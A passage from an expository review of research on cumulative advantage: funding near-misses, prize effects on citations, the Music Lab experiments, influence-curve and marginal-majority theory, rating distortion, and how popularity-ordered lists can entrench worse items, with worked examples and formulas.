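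Better research does not seem to explain this gap, because publications and citations did not jump at the funding line. Part of the explanation is that 59 percent of narrow winners applied for a mid-career grant, against 40 percent of narrow losers. Among those who applied, the success rates work out to about 44 percent for winners and 25 percent for losers. If the winners had applied just as often but succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a second grant, compared with about 10 percent of the losers. Applying more often therefore accounts for about 5 of the 16 percentage points.

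The rest is harder to explain. Committees may have favoured people who already had a grant, or the first grant may have given winners time to write better proposals. The people who chose to reapply may also have differed between the two groups. The results apply only to applicants near the funding line, so they can't show what would happen if a clearly weaker applicant won a grant by luck.

The Dutch gap also looks unusually large. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20 percent of applicants just above the funding cut-off later won further funding, against 18 percent of those just below. For all applicants the figures were 26 and 15 percent, so comparing all winners with all losers would have made the effect look several times larger. Earlier winners were more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not clearly give them higher scores. Most of the programmes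 had no strict cut-off, so researchers had to estimate where it fell, which makes this comparison less reliable than the Dutch one.

Results for early-career medical grants in the United Kingdom are closer to the Dutch ones. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that winners went on to bring in more research income than non-winners but did not otherwise differ in academic output. Among women, however, winners improved their citations more than non-winners.

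An early advantage doesn't always keep growing. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares applicants to the US National Institutes of Health who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Those who missed it received $0.29 million less per person from the agency over the first five years. In the next five years the difference disappeared, and their research performed better than the narrow winners'. However, the sample leaves out people who stopped applying, and they may have been the weaker researchers among those who missed funding.

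### Papers that came before the prize

*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, working paper 2012, final version 2014) studies scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious honour in American biomedical research. Such a prize can bring money and good students, which may improve the winner's later work. The study therefore counts citations only to papers the scientists had published before they won, which the prize could not have improved.

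Azoulay and colleagues matched each winner's paper with a very similar one by a scientist who came close to winning. The two papers had nearly the same citation trend up to the award, so if the winner's paper then pulled ahead, the most likely reason was the author's new status.

Winners' papers received 12 percent more citations than expected, according to MDedge's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*, and Azoulay and colleagues describe the gain as small and short-lived. It was larger for papers published shortly before the award and for scientists who were less well known at the time. It was also larger when readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality, for instance if it came from a low-impact journal or a new area of science. The effect looked considerably bigger when the researchers adjusted for differences between scientists but not between papers,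 so cruder studies of reputation may overstate it.

Matching can only adjust for differences that researchers can measure. If the institute was good at spotting scientists whose older work was about to take off, some of the 12 percent reflects its judgement rather than the prize. But the study was designed to exclude whatever winners gained from extra money and students, so the total benefit of winning could be larger.

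Azoulay and colleagues also describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack that comes closer to an experiment. Engineers often propose internet standards in groups, and "et al." sometimes happened to hide some of their names. Proposals drew fewer downloads when "et al." hid a well-known author's name than when it hid an obscure author's.

### Careers with randomly timed hits

If every success made the next one more likely, a scientist's papers should do better after a breakthrough than before it. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tests this on the careers of 2,887 physicists and of scientists in several other fields. Citations per paper, counted ten years after publication, did not rise after a scientist's most-cited paper, and that paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Scientists do tend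 to have their biggest hit in the first twenty years of their career, but the number of papers they publish each year explains this entirely.

Sinatra and colleagues fitted the data with a simple model. The citations of paper $a$ by scientist $i$ are

$$c_{ia} = Q_i\, p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the luck of the project and $Q_i$ is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout the career. By their estimates, the logarithm of $p$ has a variance of 0.93 across papers and the logarithm of $Q$ a variance of 0.21. Luck therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the logarithm of citations, and the stable factor for the rest.

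This result can be reconciled with the evidence from grants and prizes. $Q$ is calculated from citations, so it can reflect a famous employer or a good reputation as well as ability, and an advantage that a scientist already had at the start of a career would look the same as talent. An advantage that grew with each success should make $Q$ rise over time, but Sinatra and colleagues found that it was stable. This is good evidence against strong feedback from one paper to the next. However, a temporary gain of 12 percent, like the one after a Howard Hughes appointment, could easily go unnoticed among such large random differences.

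The result doesn't rule out feedback within a single paper's citations, which preferential attachment models describe. If a few lucky early citations led to hundreds more, all of them would show up in the model as a high $p$. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which covers films, songs and books as well as science, acknowledges that measures of public success may already contain a rich-get-richer effect. The same distinction applies to music platforms, where a hit could keep gaining plays because it is popular without helping the artist's next song.

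Successful papers may not be randomly timed within careers in every field. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) looked at runs of successful papers in 45 fields. These runs were unusually common both early and late in careers in 21 fields, and early but not late in another 18. Earlier success causing later success could produce these runs, but so could a scientist finding a productive topic and staying with it.

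### How strong the feedback is

The random gifts and the Dutch funding cutoff provide good evidence that success often helps to cause more success. The evidence for runaway growth is much weaker. On Kickstarter, the first donor mattered far more than the next three, the effect on petitions was close to zero, and the citation gain after a prize soon faded. The Dutch funding gap kept widening for eight years, but the comparable American gap closed.

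Feedback may be stronger in other populations. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents chose from 114 scientific papers. The researchers set up ten pairs of communities, with ten agents in each community. For each pair, they picked 20 papers at random. They gave ten of these papers a head start of five selections each in one community, and gave the other ten the same head start in the other community. This let them compare the same paper with and without a head start.

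Agents chose the boosted papers 60 percent of the time and the same papers without a boost 14 percent of the time. The difference was 43 percentage points for the first five agents and 48 for the last five, so it showed no sign of fading. Ten agents are too few to show where the process would end, and the result is weak evidence about people, who may pay less attention to a count.

This evidence leaves two gaps on the question of entrenchment. In all the experiments and near ties, the lucky group was about as good as the unlucky one, so none of them compared a boosted weaker item with a better rival. None of them tested a recommender either. Reddit's score-based order came closest, while the other experiments mostly measured how people react to a number or a title. Van de Rijt's group concluded in 2014 that cumulative advantage alone might be too weak to produce the runaway inequality often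 blamed on it. But they limited this conclusion to cases without differences in quality or "structural sources of advantage", and the top slot in a feed is a structural advantage.

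## When an early lead lasts and when it is corrected

The third premise of the entrenchment argument is that feedback is strong enough to hold back a better item. To test it, researchers need to know how many people would choose each item without seeing how popular it is. They also need to run the same competition several times, because they cannot tell from a single run whether the winner deserved to win or was lucky.

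### The Music Lab

The Music Lab, an experimental website that opened in 2004, met both requirements. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe how 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could play, rate and download the songs. One in five saw only band and song names, and the downloads in this independent group provide a measure of each song's appeal. The software randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

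The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about half of the visitors each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

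| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, without counts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini coefficient, with counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Average difference in a song's share between two groups, without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average difference in a song's share between two worlds, with counts | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The average song got about 2 percent of downloads, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. The songs with the most appeal never did very badly in any world, and those with the least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

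The second experiment changed the layout and the order together, so the rise from 0.35 to 0.51 may not be due to popularity ranking alone. The column layout did not raise inequality by itself, since the independent group saw the same column in random order and had a coefficient of only 0.20. Still, people may rely more on download counts when they have to scroll through a long list. Salganik and colleagues also report that 36 percent of visitors were female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second, because they recruited from different parts of the same website, although they doubt that this mattered much.

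These figures measure concentration and path dependence. They do not show whether any song was entrenched, because a song's share can differ between worlds without a worse song ever beating a better one.

To find where other people's choices made a difference, Krumme and colleagues split each download into two steps, picking a song to play and then deciding whether to keep it. They built a model in which the counts affect only the first step. It gave Gini coefficients of 0.40 and 0.52 for the two experiments, fairly close to the actual 0.35 and 0.51. The model achieved this without assuming that the counts changed what people thought of a song after hearing it, though that doesn't prove they had no such effect. If popularity mainly affects what people try, a better song can recover as long as enough people still try it.

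The recovery may be slow. Krumme and colleagues also ran their model of the second experiment for 100,000 plays, forty times as long as the real one. By the end, simulated listeners were downloading 51 songs per 100 plays instead of about 39, a sign that they were finding better songs. But a song's share differed between worlds by about 0.8 percentage points on average, down from 1.2. In simulated worlds without counts, the difference almost vanished.

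### Turning the charts upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, gave the worse songs a false lead in an experiment with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, two worlds switched to inverted download counts. The most popular song swapped its count and list position with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Popularity also followed appeal less closely, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

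In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same data by treating the inversion as 24 contests, each between two songs that had swapped counts. In 20 of them, the swap gave the lead to the less appealing song, and that lead then shrank in every case, in both worlds. The most extreme contest was between the former number one, now at the bottom of the list, and the former number 48, now at the top. Among the second half of the participants, the former number one still drew more downloads, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

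Both accounts can be right, because a false count can bring a song more downloads than it would otherwise have had while a better song gains them even faster. The experiment ended while the leads were still shrinking, so nobody knows whether all of them would have disappeared.

Van de Rijt also compared the first and second halves of the downloads in the 2006 worlds, where the counts were genuine. The measure was the rank correlation between songs' downloads and their appeal, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly. Small samples never match perfectly, so van de Rijt used random samples of the same size from the independent group as a benchmark. In the first experiment, the average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost equal to the benchmark of 0.79. In the second, which listed popular songs first, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the benchmark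 of 0.75.

The correlation fell in one world of the second experiment, where a song that was not especially popular elsewhere got more downloads in both halves than the song that came first in all the other worlds. Van de Rijt considers the correction close to complete in both experiments, but the figures support this better for the randomly ordered grid than for the list sorted by popularity.

### The influence curve

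Van de Rijt explains self-correction by comparing the share of past choices that went to the less appealing option, A, with the chance that the next person chooses A. If the chance is lower than the share, each new group of people pulls the share down. A can keep its lead only if, at some share above one half, the chance is at least as high as the share.

Suppose that only 15 percent of people would choose A over B without seeing what others chose, but 95 percent of the first group to arrive choose A by chance. The second group gives equal weight to its own taste and the crowd's choices, so 55 percent choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. Popularity has almost quadrupled A's chances, but they are still far below the first group's 95 percent. Once the second group is as large as the first, A's overall share has fallen to 75 percent. The next arrivals then choose A 45 percent of the time, halfway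 between 15 and 75, so most of them pick B.

If everyone keeps following the halfway rule and the share updates after every choice, A's share once the total number of choices has grown by a factor of $n$ is about

$$x = 0.15 + \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A loses its majority when the total is about five times the size of the first group. When the total is a hundred times the size of the first group, A has 23 percent. Everyone in this example follows the crowd to some extent, yet in the long run A gets the same 15 percent it would get if nobody did.

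The influence curve plots the chance that the next person chooses option A against A's current share, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. A's share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and fall where it is below. The share can therefore settle only where the curve crosses the diagonal on its way down. A crossing on the way up is a tipping point, and the share moves away from it in either direction. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) prove in *The marginal majority effect* that with two options, and under mild technical conditions, entrenchment is possible if and only if the less appealing option's curve is above the diagonal at some share greater than 50 percent.

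The same plot works for the urn models. For a Pólya urn, the curve is the diagonal. When song B is 1.5 times as fit as song A and attraction is proportional to plays, A's curve lies below the diagonal at every share between 0 and 100 percent. If attraction instead rises with the square of plays, the curve is above the diagonal once A has more than 60 percent of plays, and the café's ten plays put A at 92 percent.

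Van de Rijt placed the results of several older experiments on this graph. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after they had heard others give the same wrong answer. Goeree and colleagues had people guess which of two urns a ball came from, after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. Willer and colleagues showed people invented ratings before asking them to rate some wines, and Margetts and colleagues displayed petitions with different numbers of signatures.

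| Option that started ahead | Share of earlier choices | Share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong line, with everyone agreeing | 100% | 37% |
| Wrong line, with one person dissenting | 87.5% | 9% |
| Wrong urn, large majority | 90% | 77% |
| Wrong urn, smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar | 88% | 17% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |

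Every result is below the diagonal, so all these leads would have shrunk. But most of them started out very large, and a curve that is below the diagonal at 90 percent can still be above it at 52 percent. When 64 percent of earlier guesses favoured the wrong urn, 57 percent of later ones did too, which leaves open whether a wrong majority of 55 percent would have lasted.

### A head start of 93 percent

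To see what eventually happens to a false lead, van de Rijt ran an online experiment with 5,068 people, who made seven choices, each between two options, such as works of art, song clips, wallpapers or film stars running for president. The two options were deliberately close in appeal. When people saw no counts of earlier choices, 31 to 41 percent chose the less appealing option, A. In the main test, A started with 100 to 138 invented choices and B with 7 to 9, giving A about 93 percent of the total.

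The first hundred people chose A about half the time, and the next hundred somewhat less often. B ended up ahead in all seven pairs, even though A had started with a lead of more than ten to one and the two options were close in appeal. Across the roughly 3,500 people in this test, A got between 34 and 43 percent of real choices, and in six of the seven pairs that share was not significantly different from what A got without counts.

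The result changed when popularity also limited what people could choose. In a smaller test with 550 people, each person saw only the options that two randomly picked earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the person had no choice and the software recorded another A. A kept its lead in two of the seven cases.

To see why, let $x$ be A's share so far and $p$ the chance that someone who sees both options picks A. A gets the next choice if both earlier participants chose it, or if they chose differently and the newcomer prefers A. Its chance is

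$$f(x) = x^2 + 2x(1-x)\,p = x - (1-2p)\,x(1-x)$$

This is above $x$ only if $p$ is more than one half. In the two cases where A stayed ahead, 54 and 55 percent of the people who had a real choice picked A, presumably because its count remained high.

In the other five cases, fewer than half picked A, so B should eventually overtake it, but only after very many more choices. In the pair where A did worst, 35 percent picked it. If that share stayed the same, the total number of choices would have to grow more than 4,000-fold before B caught up. In the main test, B had overtaken A in all seven cases by the time the total had grown about thirtyfold.

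Few platforms hide unpopular items as completely as this test did. Van de Rijt concludes that a worse option usually stays on top because something limits what people can try, rather than because they have an urge to follow the crowd.

### A jump at the moment of taking the lead

But counts alone can sometimes be enough. The 2026 paper by Gelastopoulos, van de Rijt and colleagues considers influence curves that are not smooth. Some people may care only about which option is ahead, so a 51 percent share sways them as much as a 95 percent share. The paper calls the result the marginal majority effect and defines it as the jump, $M$, in the chance that someone chooses an option when its share moves from just below one half to just above.

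The other quantity they need is the appeal gap, $d$, which is the difference between the two options' chances when they are exactly tied. In a tie, people choose the less appealing option A with probability $(1-d)/2$. The jump adds $M/2$ to this when A is just ahead and subtracts $M/2$ when it is just behind, so just after A takes the lead its chance is

$$\frac{1-d+M}{2}$$

If $M$ is greater than $d$, this chance is more than one half, and the curve is above the diagonal just to the right of 50 percent. Because the model assumes that a larger share never makes people less likely to choose A, A's chance stays at least this high while A leads, and its share can settle above one half.

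In the two-song example, 60 percent of listeners choose B blind and 40 percent choose A, so $d$ is 0.2. If $M$ is 0.1, only 45 percent choose A even when it is ahead, so its lead decays. If $M$ is 0.3, 55 percent choose A when it is ahead and 25 percent when it is behind. If the size of the lead makes no further difference, A's share then settles at either 55 or 25 percent, depending on early luck.

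Gelastopoulos and colleagues also worked out a minimum for the chance that A ends up ahead when both options start from zero:

$$P \ge \frac{2(M-d)(1-d)}{(1-d)(1-d+M)+2M}$$

With $M = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, this comes to about 11 percent. The café's ten plays would raise A's chance to more than 86 percent. If A got 50 plays ahead, B's chance of catching up would be less than 1 in 20,000.

Influence that rises smoothly with popularity can also entrench a worse option, but only if it is strong. With an appeal gap of 0.2, the S-shaped curve that researchers often use for such choices allows entrenchment only when it is so steep that the winner takes most of the market. If influence jumps instead, a worse option can stay ahead permanently with 55 percent of the market. That market would look closely contested, so the leader's share would not reveal that it was entrenched.

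### How well the condition holds up

Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the condition against 57 questions from three experiments that repeated each choice in several separate worlds, as the Music Lab had done. Seven were van de Rijt's pairs. Another 20 came from a 2019 study by Macy and colleagues, who asked Republicans and Democrats whether they agreed with statements on social issues, after telling them which party's supporters had agreed more often. The remaining 30 were quiz questions from a 2021 study by Frey and van de Rijt, each with two possible answers and a count of earlier choices.

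For the pairs and quiz questions, the researchers estimated $M$ from how much more often people chose A when it had 50 to 60 percent of earlier choices than when it had 40 to 50 percent. They took $d$ from control groups that saw no counts, and adapted both measures to the political statements. They recorded lock-in, their term for entrenchment, if the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world.

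This happened for 28 of the 29 questions where $M$ was greater than $d$, and for 5 of 26 others. Two questions had too little data. The less appealing option finished ahead in 103 of the 280 individual worlds where $M$ was greater than $d$, and in 8 of the 249 where it was not. In an earlier version of the paper, Gelastopoulos and colleagues (2024) reported corresponding counts of 27 of 28 questions and 5 of 29.

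These figures come from using the same data to estimate the jump and to look for lock-in, which could make the theory look more accurate than it is. The 2024 version therefore included a stricter check that left out van de Rijt's pairs and used some worlds to estimate $M$ and others to look for lock-in. In that check, lock-in occurred on average for 81 percent of the questions where the condition held and 20 percent of the rest.

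At least half of the 28 cases come from the political experiment, in which participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much. A narrow lead had to have the same effect as a wide one, so the jump was built into the design. In the other two experiments, participants saw the actual counts, and many questions still produced a jump.

The short trials are a bigger problem, because the quiz worlds used to detect lock-in had only 100 people each, and a lead after 100 choices might have disappeared later. Luck alone can also produce such leads. If 45 percent of people would choose A and nobody influences anyone else, A still finishes ahead in about 13 percent of worlds with 100 people. The chance that it does so in at least one of ten worlds is about three-quarters. Some of the closest questions may therefore have passed the test by chance.

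But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. At an appeal gap of 0.2, chance alone would put A ahead in at least one of ten worlds only about 16 percent of the time. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also found that the difference between $M$ and $d$ explained the outcomes better than $d$ alone, especially for gaps between 0.2 and 0.35.

The theory also covers only two options. A music service offers millions of songs, and one song can overtake another at any rank. No general mathematical theory yet covers many options when both the counts and the order of the list influence people, as they did in the second Music Lab experiment.

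The jump was largest for geometry questions, where many people probably had little idea of the answer, and smaller for visual puzzles. In van de Rijt's pairs, which were mostly matters of taste, it was at most about 0.17, while the gaps in appeal ranged from about 0.19 to 0.38. For songs and videos, people's tendency to follow a narrow majority may therefore entrench a leader only when the items are very close in appeal. A ranked list can add another jump, because an item that overtakes another also gets a better position.

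### Ratings and newly made images

Star ratings work differently from download counts, because people see an average and then add a number of their own. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, studied them with a mathematical model and simulations, without human participants. Each person has a private rating $r$, sees the current average $x$, and submits

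$$R = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that this person gives to the average, between 0 and 1. If the weight is unrelated to the private rating, early ratings wash out and the average settles at the true mean.

If people who like a product are harder to sway than people who don't, the average settles too high. Suppose half of the raters privately rate a product 9 out of 10 and give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, while the other half privately rate the product 5 and give the displayed average a weight of 0.6. The true mean is 7, but the displayed average settles at about 7.7. A product with a true mean of 7.5 and no such imbalance would permanently rank below it. The average settles at about 7.7 whatever the first ratings were, so this is not entrenchment.

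Early raters can decide the final average if the weight people give to the current average also depends on how far it is from their own opinion. Kontalexi and colleagues show that the average still has only one possible final value if people give less weight to averages further from their own view. Under other patterns it can have two, particularly when opinions are polarised. In one simulation, the same 10,000 raters produced either of two final averages, depending on the order in which they arrived.

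Popularity can also affect what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues had 1,008 people create small black-and-white images in 128 separate markets. Each participant saw up to twelve recent images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. They were trying to make images that later participants would pick. In half of the markets, participants could see how often others had picked each image.

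Showing the counts made success more unequal, raising its Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69, and made the images in a market more alike. Participants who saw the counts were also less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. The researchers estimated that following popularity mostly replaced picking at random and did not make people less likely to choose an image on its merits.

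Separate raters found images from markets that showed counts less attractive and less creative than images from markets without them in the first 48 of 60 rounds. In the last twelve rounds, the difference shrank and may have reversed, possibly because smaller changes did less damage to images that were already good. The starting image also influenced later ones for longer when people saw counts, which is a form of path dependence. But each image left the market after twelve rounds, so no single image could become entrenched.

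## What ordering a list by popularity adds

In the second Music Lab experiment, visitors saw download counts in a list sorted by those counts, so the results do not show the effect of the order alone. A list ordered by popularity can create feedback even if it shows no counts and nobody wants to follow the crowd, as long as people look at the top more than the rest and the software moves what they click towards the top. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) describes this case. Its hypothetical users care only about an item's quality and its place in the list. The ranker cannot observe quality, so it uses past selections as a stand-in. The ranking can still settle with worse items above better ones.

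### How much a place is worth

Good items tend to sit near the top of most lists, so comparing clicks at different positions doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. Shuffling the list does. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues showed 401 people ten science news stories, in a new random order for each person and without showing what others had chosen. Each person opened one story. If position had no effect, each position would have drawn about 10 percent of clicks, but the top position drew about 30 percent.

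A story's place in the list affected whether people opened it but had no detectable effect on what they thought of it. Across the whole experiment, which included three other ways of ordering the stories, readers were about equally likely to recommend a story wherever it appeared. This is a weak test, because 1,621 readings spread over ten stories and ten places leave only about 16 for each combination. The result does agree with the model of the Music Lab in which download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they kept them.

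The effect is much smaller when people can easily compare everything on offer. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. When the answers were in random order, people chose the first one 52 percent of the time. In another group, the first answer was labeled the most popular, although the researchers had picked it at random, and people chose it 59 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, an effect of that size could keep a worse answer on top only if fewer than about 60 percent of people would choose the better one when the order was random and neither was labeled.

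Position can matter more in longer lists. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) showed participants a column of 20 buttons, with only three or four visible before scrolling. They estimated that moving an item up one place multiplied its chance of a click by 1.22, which compounds to a factor of about 44 over the 19 places between bottom and top. This estimate comes from a fitted model rather than shuffled lists, so it is less direct than the figure for the science stories.

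On the joke website that Pandey and colleagues built, visits fell with rank $r$ roughly as $r^{-3/2}$, the same pattern as in logs from the search engine AltaVista. At that rate, the first position would get 2.8 times as many visits as the second and about 32 times as many as the tenth. But those lists put popular items first, so part of the difference probably reflects better jokes at the top.

Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg ran follow-up experiments to the Music Lab to separate the effect of ordering items from the effect of displaying counts. Abeliuk and colleagues report that Lerman and Hogg found order alone could create as much inequality and unpredictability as the Music Lab had. Showing the most recently recommended items first made outcomes more equal and more predictable.

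### Two items and two lasting orders

Suppose 30 percent of visitors look at the first place in a list, 15 percent look at the second, and the rest look at neither. Of those who see item A, 10 percent click it. Of those who see item B, 15 percent do. Out of 10,000 visitors, the clicks are:

| Order | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | First item's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 300 | 225 | 4/7, or 57% |
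| B first | 150 | 450 | 3/4, or 75% |

Whichever item comes first gets more clicks, so both orders sustain themselves. The proportions are those of the two songs in the café example.

More generally, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the shares of visitors who look at each place, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of viewers who click A and B. A keeps the first place on average if $v_1 a > v_2 b$, which is the same as

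$$\frac{b}{a} < \frac{v_1}{v_2}$$

The better item can therefore stay stuck in second place if its advantage in appeal is smaller than first place's advantage in attention. Here the better item is 1.5 times as appealing as the other, but first place gets twice as much attention as second.

The list in effect produces a marginal majority effect, although nobody in the example cares which item is ahead. A lead of one click gives A the same advantage as a lead of a million. Under preferential attachment, by contrast, an item attracts more clicks as its share grows. Here A's share settles at 57 percent however long it leads, and B keeps getting the other 43 percent.

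Which of the two orders wins depends on luck. In *Sequential choice and self-reinforcing rankings*, Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues (2022) derived each item's chance of ending up ahead. If the items are tied and the software breaks ties at random for each visitor, the next click goes to A with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.6.

If A gets it, A is one click ahead. From there B draws three clicks for every four on A, and a standard result on random walks puts the chance that B ever draws level at 3/4. A therefore escapes for good with probability 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If B gets the click, A draws only one click for every three on B, so B escapes with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. Otherwise the items return to a tie and the contest starts again. A's chance of ending up ahead is

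$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.2$$

The worse item therefore wins one run in five without a head start. If A begins ten clicks ahead, B catches up with probability $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 6 percent, and A ends up ahead in more than 95 percent of runs.

### When a whole list stops changing

Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) proved in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* that, under rank-based reinforcement, the order of any finite list eventually stops changing with probability one if it meets a condition. Roughly, in any pair of items, at least one must gain clicks faster than the other whenever it ranks higher. This condition holds in the two-item example and in any list where higher places get more attention and people click better items more readily.

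The proof uses the fact that each time such an item moves ahead of its rival, it has at least a fixed, nonzero chance of never falling behind again. The two items therefore cannot keep swapping places forever, just as a coin tossed repeatedly cannot land tails forever.

An order can last only if each item draws more clicks than the one directly below it. Ranking from best to worst always meets this condition, because both attention and appeal then fall down the list. If attention falls steeply, many other orders meet it too. If every item has some chance of being the only one a visitor clicks, whatever the order, the list could settle into any of the lasting orders from any starting point.

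The 2022 paper by Analytis and colleagues gives an example with three items that satisfy 80, 60 and 40 percent of users. Users read from the top and take the first item that satisfies them. Four of the six possible orders can last under popularity ranking, including the one that runs from worst to best. In that order, the worst item draws 40 percent of users, the middle item 36 percent and the best item 19 percent.

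The theorem's assumptions limit which real platforms it applies to. Each person's choice may depend on the current order, but not on the size of an item's lead or on the date, so items cannot go stale. The software must rank by all clicks since the start, because if it counted only the past day's clicks, a lead could never grow large enough to be safe from bad luck. The set of items must also stay fixed, so the theorem has little bearing on a news feed that replaces its posts every day. It also does not cover recommenders that learn a different order for each user.

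"Eventually" also has no time limit, and a long list can be extremely slow to correct itself. Suppose each place gets the estimated 1.22 times the attention of the one below, and 19 equally appealing items have held their places for a week when a new item joins at the bottom with no clicks. If the new item is only 1.2 times as appealing as the others, it cannot be expected to pass even the item directly above it.

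An item that is twice as appealing will climb all the way, since it needs to outdo only one neighbour at a time. But each item above has been collecting clicks faster than the one below. If all items gain clicks at their average rates, the list is about 2.6 weeks old when the newcomer passes its first rival. Each further place multiplies the list's age by

$$\frac{2-1}{2-1.22} \approx 1.28$$

The newcomer has 18 more items to pass, so it reaches the top after more than four years.

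### Whether users lose by it

A popularity-ordered list can still be better for users than a random one. In the two-item example, a fresh random order for each visitor would produce about 563 clicks per 10,000 visitors. Popularity ranking settles at 600 if B wins and 525 if A wins. Starting from a tie, B wins four times in five, so popularity ranking averages 585 across runs, which is better than shuffling. In the fifth of runs that A wins, though, users would be better off with a shuffled list. If A starts ten clicks ahead, the average falls to about 528, and shuffling is clearly better.

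Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated this trade-off with 1,000 items whose quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1. In some choices, an item's chance of being picked was proportional to its quality. In the others, it was proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, where $r$ was the item's popularity rank. The average quality of the chosen items was 0.67 when all choices were based on quality and 0.5, no better than picking at random, when all were based on popularity.

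When some choices followed popularity and others followed quality, the result depended on how steeply attention fell down the list. When it fell gently ($\alpha$ below 1), following popularity lowered average quality, because people chose from all over the list and its order did little to guide them to the best items. When it fell very steeply, the list settled too early on whichever items had been lucky. Near $\alpha = 1$, average quality was highest when about 30 percent of choices followed popularity, because the choices based on quality kept the order roughly right and the order steered more people to the best items.

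This model is less favorable to popularity ranking than the two-item example, because when users choose by rank, they ignore the item itself. In the two-item example, B still gets more clicks than A would in the same position. Popularity ranking may therefore help under a wider range of conditions in reality than in the simulation.

### Items that rise from the bottom

Germano and colleagues found a case in which popularity ranking lifts items from the bottom of a list instead of protecting those that start at the top, particularly if there are few of the lower items' kind. They asked 786 people whether they were cat people, dog people or neither, then had each person click one of 20 buttons for pictures of cats and dogs. The cat buttons started at the top and the dog buttons at the bottom. Half of the groups saw this order throughout, while software re-sorted the buttons by clicks for the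 other half.

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Dogs' share of clicks, fixed order | Dogs' share of clicks, popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

Under popularity ranking, three dog pictures together drew more clicks than 17 did. Germano and colleagues call this the few-get-richer effect. People who prefer dogs will scroll to find a dog picture. If there are only three, each gets enough of their clicks to move to the top, where people with no strong preference click it too. The same clicks spread over 17 pictures don't move any one of them up far.

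The result fits the rule about neighbouring places if appeal is measured per picture. Germano and colleagues estimated preferences under which dogs would draw about 66 percent of clicks if place had no effect. With three dogs, each dog would draw 22 percent and each cat 2 percent, a difference far too large for one step in the list to offset. With 17 dogs, each cat has about three times the appeal of each dog, so the cats keep their places. Popularity ranking corrected the poor starting position of the three dogs.

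In simulations, the ranking also overshot, favouring whichever kind of picture was rarer. Germano and colleagues used their estimates to simulate groups with the same mix of cat and dog people. Dog pictures drew 75 percent of clicks on average when there were three among the 20 pictures, but 47 percent when there were 17. These figures assume that people with no preference first choose between cats and dogs with equal odds, however many there are of each. If they instead picked evenly among the 20 pictures, three dogs would get only 15 percent of their blind clicks, and the effect would be weaker.

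Each condition also ran only once, with about 100 people, so luck may account for some of the differences. By chance, the popularity-ordered group with eight dogs had unusually many dog people, which may explain why its share was higher than that of the group with three. Germano and colleagues suggest that banning some sources of false news could increase total traffic to the remaining sources by the same mechanism, but they did not test this.

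### Ranking by estimated appeal

The two-item trap happens because the software compares raw clicks. With A first, A gets 300 clicks and B gets 225. But 3,000 people looked at A and only 1,500 at B, so their click rates are 10 and 15 percent. Software that divided clicks by looks would put B first, even while A had more clicks.

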